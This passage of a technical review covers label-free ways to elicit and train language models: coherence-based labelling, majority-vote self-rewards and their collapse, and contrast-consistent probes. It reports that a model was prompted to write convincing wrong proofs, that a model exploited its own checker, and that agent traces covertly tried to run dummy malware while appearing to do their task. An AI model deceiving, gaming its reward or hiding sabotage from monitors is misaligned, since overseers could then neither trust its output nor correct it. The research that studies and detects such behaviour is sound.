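The main theorem, which concerns semi-supervised learning, builds on a bound on how far accuracy on N known answers, drawn at random, can be from accuracy on all questions. If L = −χ is the description length, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

difference in accuracy ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

The bound holds for all sets of answers at once, so it still applies after a search for the best set. With 2,000 questions, 500 known answers and δ = 5%, the bound is 25 percentage points if the model gives each answer 99% probability given the others. If the model gives each answer 90%, the bound is 78 points, which is close to useless. There is no bound without known answers.

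The learner in the theorem picks the answers that maximise accuracy on the known questions minus a penalty for description length. How many bits a set of answers takes depends on the prior, the probabilities assigned to sets of answers beforehand. Qiu and colleagues ask which prior gives the best guarantee, and find that accuracy is at least

(terms that don't depend on the prior) − √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))) · KL(Q ‖ P)

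where Q is the distribution that the true answers come from, P is the prior, and small corrections are left out. The guarantee is best when the prior is as close as possible to the true distribution. For language, they argue, the closest prior anyone has is a pretrained model.

Qiu and colleagues caution that a prior that maximises a lower bound isn't necessarily the best one in practice, because the bound may be loose. One could subtract something from any valid bound and find a method that is "optimal" for the new bound. A method with the best worst-case performance can also do worse than others on typical cases. They haven't compared coherence with other ways of penalising complexity, and call that comparison the most important next step.

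The theorem also assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length, so its guarantee must hold except with a tiny probability δ. This makes the bound very weak at realistic sizes. In the example with 2,000 questions and 90% probabilities, the description length is 304 bits. If "much larger" means ten times, the guaranteed accuracy is below zero until there are about 6,000 known answers, three times the number of questions. Even with 99% probabilities, getting above zero takes nearly 600 known answers. The theorem gives a reason to prefer a pretrained prior over a worse one, but it doesn't explain why ICM works without any labels.

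### The conjecture about training without labels

For the case without labels, Qiu and colleagues propose that the prior already contains them. They treat the pretraining data as a long list of earlier answers. The joint coherence of the earlier and new answers equals the coherence of the earlier ones plus the coherence of the new ones given the earlier ones. Because the earlier answers are fixed, making the new answers as coherent as possible under the pretrained model also maximizes the coherence of the whole collection.

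They conjecture that this is roughly equivalent to the learner in the theorem, which balances known answers against description length, if the number of unlabelled questions is right. That number should be roughly proportional to the number of relevant examples in the pretraining data. Their argument assumes without proof that training loss is approximately linear in accuracy and that averages per question stabilize as the number of questions grows. None of their theorems depends on the conjecture.

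If the theory is right, too many unlabelled questions can outweigh what the model learned in pretraining. That would fit the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw on larger training sets. But nobody has counted the relevant pretraining examples for those tasks, and feedback between rounds explains the collapse more directly.

### Preliminary experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested a faster form of Gibbs sampling with the one-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.2, which wrote out full solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, a random quarter of 100 solved questions went into the prompt, and the model answered the other 75 again. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Keeping more of the old answers in each round gave smaller gains.

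They also report a peak of 45.9%, reached around round 20 on average. This figure appears to average each run's best round, which can only be identified with golden labels. The pure form of the method was unstable and sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers, so they drew half of the new answers using the starting prompt instead of the current one.

A second experiment added 200 test questions that never entered the prompt. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the improvement isn't limited to the questions whose answers the model kept revising. In the version that kept a quarter, accuracy on the 100 training questions rose from 23.3% to 44.9%. This was a much larger gain than in the first experiment, although the setup was supposedly the same.

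Most of these gains may come from abilities that better prompting would also bring out. Meta reports 44.4% on GSM8K for the same model, though with a different prompt. The starting scores on training and test questions differ by seven points, even though both sets come from the same benchmark, so the prompts probably differed. A control with random answers in the prompt would help settle this.

Another experiment used coherence to detect deception. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and, when told to, incorrect but convincing ones. A small judge model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it read them separately. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much the probability of solutions to about five related problems rose when the judge read them together. It rose more for the honest solutions. The researchers suggest that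 a false argument has to leave out facts that would expose it, so it fits worse with other arguments on the same topic. But the difference may also arise because honest solutions to related problems share more methods and wording. It is also unclear whether the measure would work on a model trained to deceive.

Finally, the researchers tested which kind of model makes the best prior. They used base, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 to measure the coherence of eight chat models' answers to open-ended research questions, then compared coherence with each chat model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. As the prior model grew larger, the match between coherence and rating improved fastest for base models, then for reasoning models, and most slowly for chat models. This agrees with the theorem, under which a prior should model the world and not people's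 preferences. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only eight chat models and the ratings measure popularity rather than truth.

### Coherent but false

One objection to searching for coherent answers is that a conspiracy theory can also be highly coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that a falsehood that conflicts with the pretraining data scores poorly from the start. They add that, for the method to succeed, the true set of answers must have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the prior. They accept that the method may settle on coherent falsehoods if this condition fails.

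Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a search using coherence alone will find the true answers. Suppose a model gives one false set of answers 50% probability, the true set 30%, and twenty other sets 1% each. The true set takes 1.74 bits, and a set sampled from the model takes about 2.35 on average, so the condition is met. But the false set takes only one bit, so a search for the most coherent answers will choose it. The search finds the true set only if that set is more probable than every other one. Known answers to a few questions could rule out the false set, but without them nothing in the procedure favours the truth.

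A popular misconception could well be such a rival, since people repeat it in many places and defend it with arguments that fit together. Qiu and colleagues point out that defences of slavery eventually failed because they conflicted with other principles and new observations. But a model that only revises its own answers gets no outside information, including new observations.

In one of their own experiments, coherence pushed answers in an unhelpful direction. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as one from someone who had just lost a job, and resampled the answers for 2,048 rounds. Although the science answers were the majority, they gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Photosynthesis became "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The experiment measured style, not accuracy,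 and the researchers say they chose the clearest of three setups. Still, the answers became more alike without becoming better. Canavan and colleagues have also built datasets where a false concept prevails.

### Consistency in small sets

Real methods can compare only a limited number of answers at a time. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open question whether consistency over any fixed number of problems is enough in practice for consistency overall. Related claims were easy to find in the ICM experiments, but in general the model would have to discover which of countless other questions bear on the one it is answering. AISI also asks whether such training could correct a model that starts out misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers don't want.

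Checking small groups of claims doesn't guarantee that the whole set is logically consistent. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample similar to this one, which uses a four-sided die. The three statements are that the roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 2 or 3. Any two can be true together, but all three can't. ICM's consistency rules compare two claims at a time, so rules of that kind would let a model label all three True. Larger checks can fail in the same way. With a six-sided die, the statements could be that the roll isn't 1, that it isn't 2, and so on up to 6. Any five of these can be true together, but all six can't.

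A contradiction can also stay hidden because nobody asks the question that would reveal it. Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who holds that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model could support both policies in separate conversations, and the contradiction would appear only if someone also asked about supply and compared all three answers.

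Irving nevertheless hopes that checks on small sets could work well enough. The assumption behind them doesn't have to be exactly true if researchers know how it fails and leave enough margin for error. In the same document, Rohin Shah discusses the idea with Irving and is more doubtful, because a more capable model can search more arguments for one that exploits the gap. Shah suggests that the checks may have to get larger as the model becomes more capable.

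## Training runs rewarded by the model's own agreement or confidence

Reinforcement learning without labels usually rewards the model for agreement among its answers to one question or for its confidence, which are simpler signals than coherence across many questions. Zuo and colleagues published an early version, TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), in 2025. It applies the majority-vote reward to the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers.

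He et al. compared the majority-vote reward with four rewards for confidence. In the table, a response has T tokens, yₜ is the token at position t, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at that position. U is the uniform distribution, and H is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among the samples, otherwise 0 |
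| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) |

Majority voting uses only the final answers. Self-certainty and token-level entropy measure how concentrated each next-token distribution is, regardless of which token the model picked. The last two rewards depend on the probability of the tokens the model wrote.

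The early gains can be large. If training only made the model's answers to each question more consistent, the trained model could at best match a majority vote over the original model's answers. But when He and colleagues ran TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the trained model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model. They conclude that TTRL improves the model's ability and not just its consistency. That may be too strong, because the difference amounts to about five problems on a test that this model had partly memorised, and training may also have corrected a poor response format. The result does show that updates on one problem can change the answers to others.

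### The rise and the fall

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, and DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. He and colleagues trained one copy with rewards based on majority votes and another with rewards based on true answers, then tested both on three American maths contests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, the majority-vote copy matched or beat the other on all three. Later its scores fell while its reward kept rising, so a developer without the true answers would have seen only the rising reward.

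One reason for the early parity is that many responses still get the correct reward when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer gets two of eight votes, one wrong answer gets three, and three other wrong answers get one each. The vote wrongly rewards the three responses that gave the winning answer and wrongly gives zero to the two correct ones, but it correctly gives zero to the other three. Once the leading wrong answer has taken all eight votes, every reward on that question is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors on different questions share a component. If they don't, they would largely cancel when training averages over a batch, which is another possible reason for the parity.

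He and colleagues also tested whether poor training settings caused the decline. With majority voting, the model collapsed within 180 steps when it used 32 samples per question and within 220 when it used 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with eight or fewer, because larger votes strengthen the most common answer faster. Splitting each batch into single-question updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used responses and rewards from an earlier version of the model. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

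The claim that every such reward leads to collapse has the least support for self-certainty. In He and colleagues' tests, training with it stayed stable for a full pass through the data with any number of samples, though it improved the model little. Longer runs suggest this stability is temporary. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models for ten passes through a smaller maths dataset, and self-certainty eventually produced overconfident repetition.

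In the study that trained on each of 25 problems separately, only three greedy answers changed between right and wrong, which helps explain both halves of the curve. On the other 22 problems, 100 rounds of training with the trajectory-level entropy reward made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the one case where a right answer became wrong, the response with the highest reward had alternated between correct and incorrect during training. Sharpening like this can quickly raise the average accuracy of samples, but it corrects few mistakes.

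### Three kinds of failure

He et al. tuned each reward separately and found three patterns of failure. Runs rewarded by majority voting or self-certainty declined slowly. The probability reward made answers very short, and the two entropy rewards produced answers filled with repetition.

The last two patterns follow from the formulas. Suppose every token in a response has a 90% probability. A 10-token response then has a total probability of 35% and a 20-token response 12%, so the probability reward favours the shorter one even if it leaves out necessary reasoning. He and colleagues suggest averaging the log-probability over tokens, which removes this bias. But this average is the same as their trajectory-level entropy reward, which can favour longer, repetitive responses. Both responses in the example average −0.105, and adding 80 tokens of predictable repetition at 99.9% each to the longer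 one would raise its average to −0.022.

Majority voting avoids both problems because it doesn't score the text. When it fails, the model typically gives the same answer to many different questions. Ye and colleagues observed the same final answer across entire batches, and even from one batch to the next.

### Why small training sets hold up

He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Three repetitions with 32 and 512 problems all gave the same result, although the model saw each problem far more often in the smaller set. Training on the smaller set remained stable even when nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

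Their explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. GRPO also stops learning from a problem once all the sampled answers agree, because every advantage is then zero. The model soon reached near-complete agreement on the 32 problems, so little training signal remained.

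Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a mathematical account of why the number of problems matters. Each problem in the model has two possible answers. If p is the probability of one of them and three samples vote, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This always favours the answer that is already ahead. The problems also share a parameter that moves them all towards the same answer, as a language model's preference for a particular number might. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets the signal from all of them.

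At first the pushes on the shared parameter balance, since different problems favour different answers. A small random shift upsets this balance. As long as the favourites have less than about 79% probability, the problems whose favourite gained from the shift push harder than those whose favourite lost, so the shift grows. Above 79%, it fades. Sharpening therefore has to make the problems confident before the shared shift overwhelms them, and this takes longer when there are more problems. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

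N = 2.6 / (λ² · G)

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter and G is larger for less confident models. The 2.6 comes from simulations. If the favourites start at 62% and λ is 0.1, the formula gives about 500 problems, compared with 536 in the simulation. Above that number, agreement reached nearly 100% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. (The closeness to He and colleagues' threshold means little, because Ding chose the value of λ.)

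Ding also trained a small neural network to identify which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version with no parameter that could push every answer the same way never collapsed, and collapse returned when Ding restored such a parameter. This supports the proposed cause, but the theory's quantitative predictions were much less reliable. One network that it predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model. The theory also predicts that more samples per vote should slightly protect against collapse, whereas He and colleagues saw faster collapse with more samples.

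Small training sets suit test-time training, in which the model trains on the test questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Ye and colleagues found a drawback with a three-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Averaged over five maths tests, training with majority voting on the test questions raised the accuracy of single answers from 27.6% to 33.2%, but lowered the chance that at least one of several samples was right from 46.3% to 37.0%.

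### Collapse as a measurement

Models differ greatly in how long they can train this way before collapsing. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, and the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces stayed stable throughout. He et al. propose using this difference to choose which model to train with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their measure, the model collapse step, is the first step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those the true answers would give.

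A model should take longer to collapse if its most likely answers are mostly right, and such a model should also gain more from true rewards. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from one pass of ordinary training. The time of collapse predicted these gains better than the usual measure, how much more often a model solves a problem in 256 attempts than in one.

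The test can be quick because settings that speed up collapse largely preserve the ranking of models. When each update used a single question, the seven models collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These runs took 1.19 billion tokens, as He and colleagues estimate, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers.

The correlation is based on only seven models, whose results fall into two clusters, so it may mostly separate a weak group from a strong one. In He and colleagues' runs, the smaller of two related models also tended to last longer before collapsing, and it would be odd to conclude that the smaller one is the better candidate for training. They say that the measure needs no golden labels, which is true of the training, but finding the collapse step as they define it requires comparing the rewards with true answers.

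### Rewards from an outside check

A reward can also come from a procedure that doesn't rely on the model to evaluate its own answers. A program can run code against tests or compare a proposed solution to an integral with numerical values, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a proof. He et al. call these external rewards, a category that also includes rewards for predicting the next part of an existing text, since the text supplies the answer.

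Suppose a model solves a problem in one of 100 attempts and usually gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote rewards the wrong answer and makes the right one rarer still. If an exact checker rewards the right answer instead, five fully optimised rounds would raise its probability from 1% to 60%, under the update formula from the theory of single questions with β = 1. An exact checker can therefore overcome the model's initial preference, but coverage still matters because the checker can't reward a solution that the model never produces.

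He et al. argue that such checks stay equally reliable as models improve. This holds for a proof checker, provided the formal statement matches what people meant. It is less certain for code, where a stronger model may find more ways to pass incomplete tests without solving the problem.

Their experiment on this point is only indirect evidence, because the model did the checking itself. The task was Countdown, which involves combining given numbers, each used once, to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The model wrote an expression and then answered a separate prompt asking whether it was valid. Training on these verdicts worked much better than training on the trajectory-level entropy reward. The verdicts' accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, but then recovered to above 50%, and the share of correct expressions kept rising.

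This resembles the generation-verification gap more than an outside check, and it depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The base model improved with only one of two checking prompts. An instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

### Attempts to prevent collapse

Several 2026 methods delay collapse or block one form of it, but none has been shown to remove it. The most direct attempt is by Ye and colleagues, who noticed that majority-vote training changed the model's probabilities far more on the tokens of the final answer than on the reasoning before it. A model can easily earn the reward by making one answer likely regardless of the question. Their method still computes rewards from the final answers but blocks updates on the answer tokens, so training directly changes only the reasoning and formatting.

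With this block, training remained stable for ten passes, or about 590 steps, while accuracy with majority voting fell almost to zero. Removing the block brought the collapse back. With partial blocks, training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, declined slowly at half and collapsed quickly at three-quarters. The full method, which also has the model compare pairs of solutions, averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.4% for the best majority-vote checkpoint and 43.9% for training on true answers.

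This is good evidence that updates on answer tokens cause the usual collapse. It is weaker evidence that training would stay stable indefinitely, because He and colleagues' best majority-vote run lasted about 1,000 steps, though with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. The method still rewards reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem either, since Ye and colleagues found that a base model with 14 billion parameters avoided immediate collapse under majority voting but declined late in training.

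*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to decide how much to trust each vote. For every question, it summarises the activations of eight responses and measures how widely these vary and in how many directions. A question counts for more when its responses vary widely along a moderate number of directions, ideally about three of the seven possible. Within a question, a response counts for more when it varies in the same directions as the others. This weighting does not change the vote itself. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six maths benchmarks.

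| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 37.7 |
| Token-level entropy | 37.2 | 22.4 |
| Self-certainty | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Majority vote | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote with SpeCal | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| True answers | 46.7 | 51.1 |

SpeCal closes most of the remaining gap to training rewarded with true answers. But the runs stopped at 500 steps, when the score with plain majority voting was still far above its starting point, so they don't show whether SpeCal prevents the later decline.

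Another approach is to reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses training on a single problem and finds two thresholds for the strength of such a reward. Below the lower one, the model always settles on one answer, and above the upper one it always keeps several. In between, the outcome depends on where the model starts. A fixed bonus for rare answers works if GRPO adds it before dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but not if it adds it afterwards. A likely reason is that this division enlarges the penalty for disagreement as agreement grows, while a bonus added afterwards stays the same size. For example, a single dissenting sample has an advantage of −2.6 when the other seven of eight agree, and −7.9 when the other 63 of 64 agree.

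Rewarding varied answers isn't enough to keep a model accurate. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across a batch, which stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another rule unrelated to the sums.

Other methods bring in outside information. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 when the reward came from other models' consensus, compared with 1.5 points from its own majority and 5.5 from true answers. Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. But a model with seven billion parameters did slightly better with its own majority on two of three tests. *The Race Is Decided Early!* lists other methods that address wrong majorities, including one that uses tools to verify attempts before the majority is taken.

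*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) adds true labels for selected questions. This substantially reduced collapse when an oracle that knew the true answers chose the questions, often ones where the majority answer was wrong. Without the oracle, a developer would have to guess which majority answers are wrong before obtaining labels.

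## Tests built to make self-labelling fail

To find out which conditions a method depends on, researchers can plant a condition they expect to defeat it in a dataset where they know the right answers. High scores on ordinary benchmarks don't reveal these conditions. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and used prompts and filters to make sure that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. They always counted that poem as the better one, to represent a personal preference for poems about the sun. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than random guessing.

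The model could surely identify which poem contained the word "sun", but nothing indicated that the labels were about this. Self-labelling can recover a concept only if the model is able to apply it and the prompt and unlabelled examples make that concept the salient one. A full set of labels that followed the sun rule might have high mutual predictability, because a model could infer the rule from enough examples. But ICM's search starts from random labels, so nothing steers it toward that set.

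Although ICM's accuracy was at chance, its labels weren't necessarily random. They may have followed some ordinary idea of a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun.

A prompt can sometimes make the right concept salient. Mahbub and colleagues did this for most groups by naming the people whose opinions they wanted. ICM's labels also had to fit together. When the researchers swapped them for equally accurate but less coherent ones, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points on both sets of opinion surveys. On the national surveys, the model did no better than with no examples.

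### Looking for truth in a model's activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It ignores the model's answers and looks for a representation of truth in its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. They hoped to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. CCS works in four steps:

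1. Turn each question into two statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each statement.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
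4. Train a probe to turn these activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The training uses no labels. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p₋ the probability for the "No" statement, the probe minimises the average of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

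Averaged over five models and ten datasets, accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for zero-shot answers adjusted so that the model chose each answer equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. These questions lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. The unfamiliar prompt may therefore have caused the drop, which makes the result weaker evidence of hidden knowledge.

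Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. PCA reached 70.1% accuracy when applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, although it has no rule about negations. They took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature inside language models. The result also suggests that CCS might work by finding the most prominent feature, which happened to match the right answer on these datasets.

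### Other features that fit equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue for this second reading in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They begin with a short proof that works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. A probe can give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, and give the "No" statement the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect loss of zero even though it detects only that property.

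A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. With a slightly corrected loss, for any such probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect a probe's answers to be true. What the probe learns depends on which features training finds most easily. The theorems don't show that training would find these alternative probes, or that a linear probe could express them.

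Farquhar and colleagues added an irrelevant word to prompts containing film reviews, ending a random half with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. CCS, PCA and a clustering method had all done well on the original reviews, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) on the altered prompts. PCA and clustering separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

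Few real datasets contain anything that odd, so the next test added an opinion, again chosen at random: "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. With a chat-style model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer.

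Farquhar and colleagues expect the methods that follow CCS to have this problem too. Representing what different people believe should be useful to a model trained on human text, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They also point out that their experiment doesn't quite establish that the probes detect Alice's beliefs, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt.

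A subtler test avoids this objection. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The final question gave no hint of her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer Alice would give when the topic was a company, while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly predicted the correct topic.

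Even ordinary changes in wording affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, asking for literal answers that avoid common myths improved it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. That goes a little far, because TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid myths, and the instruction also clarifies that task.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to this critique. ICM does score much higher than CCS, by 10 points on GSM8K verification, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca. But these datasets contain no deliberately added feature that competes with the intended one. Labels that tracked the words "Banana" and "Shed" would be very easy to predict from one another, so mutual predictability by itself doesn't exclude them. ICM's advantage is that its prompt specifies a particular concept.

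### Salient but false cues

Canavan and colleagues tested how much protection such a prompt gives. They ran several methods on Llama 3.1 base models: zero-shot prompting, prompts with random labels, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, CCS, PCA and the easy-to-hard probe trained on number comparisons. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

In each prompt of the first test, the researchers showed the eight-billion-parameter Llama a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem and asked which was more correct. They attached a cue to one of the two solutions at random, so the cue carried no information about correctness. They ran a separate experiment for each kind of cue.

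| Cue added to one solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| "A professor said the answer is" followed by that solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible but somewhat circular, since the drop in accuracy is also their evidence for salience. The drop may also be large because professors are usually right about school maths, which makes a professor's answer a reasonable guide when the model's own answer is uncertain. Nothing available to the model showed that this professor was guessing.

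The next tests used features that already exist in real data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues used a version in which each statement has one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method gave labels that mostly tracked political leaning, as intended. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

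The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this.

These results make success on a single concept hard to interpret. The methods appeared to follow the prompt when it asked about political leaning or toxicity, but tests with the less salient concept showed that the prompt often had not determined their labels. Qiu and colleagues' theory allows for such failures, since a false set of answers can be more coherent than the true one.

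Missing knowledge may explain part of the failure on LIAR. A model with eight billion parameters probably can't check many claims about American politics from memory, but it can easily recognise which side a claim favours. A larger model might do better, though a task beyond human ability could be as hard for it as LIAR is for the smaller model.

### Unbalanced training data

Most benchmarks for these methods have about as many true claims as false ones, but real data may be less balanced. Someone who wants to find malicious code, for example, will mostly have harmless code to train on.

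CCS and PCA should work poorly if every claim in the training set is false. Every "Yes" statement is then false and every "No" statement is true. Subtracting the average of each group is meant to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", but it should also remove the difference between true and false.

To test this, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set, as expected, but did as well or better when trained on only incorrect ones.

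Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones, since some contain an obvious mistake and others a subtle one. The activations may therefore still differ in how wrong the model represents a solution as being, even after the averages are removed. Whatever the cause, the result shows that an argument about how a method should fail can wrongly predict when it will fail.

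The second dataset, which is closer to real use, consists of sequences of ten computer commands that GPT-4o mini issued in earlier tests of AI agents. In each sequence, the model either carried out an assigned task or tried to download and run a dummy malware file while appearing to do the task. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

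With 99% or 100% safe sequences, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Surprisingly, labels on simple number comparisons helped it detect malware. Since the probe never trains on the command data, an imbalance there can't harm it. But with the eight-billion-parameter Llama it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with the same model when trained on a balanced set.

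The unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set, so imbalance was not the only difficulty. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method could sort them by length without separating safe from malicious.

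A probe could also gain accuracy on these data by recognising which model wrote the commands rather than whether they are malicious. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

### Questions with no definite answer

A useful method should also indicate when its labels are uncertain. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and scores in between for the opinions, which are neither true nor false.

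They measured this with relative confidence, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions. If M stands for the scores on maths and P for those on politics, then

relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of M − mean of P)²]

If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same mean but the political scores are spread half as widely, it is 80%. It approaches 100% as the political scores cluster around the maths mean.

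Some methods ranked maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But on these data, relative confidence stayed below 60% for every method that didn't use golden labels. Their scores for political opinions were typically about as extreme as those for sums.

Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but marked every politically liberal answer correct. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. This also lowers relative confidence, because it moves the two averages apart, but it isn't really overconfidence. For instance, if the spreads are equal and the averages are two standard deviations apart, relative confidence falls to 25%.

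A probe trained on golden labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did much better, so the activations contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of question. But those targets marked which claims were political, so the probe may have learned only to recognise the subject. A research question just beyond a model's ability would be harder to spot, since it could look exactly like the ones the model can answer.

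### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, hoping that at least one would track the truth even if the most salient feature was something else. The probes were either random directions or the leading PCA components.

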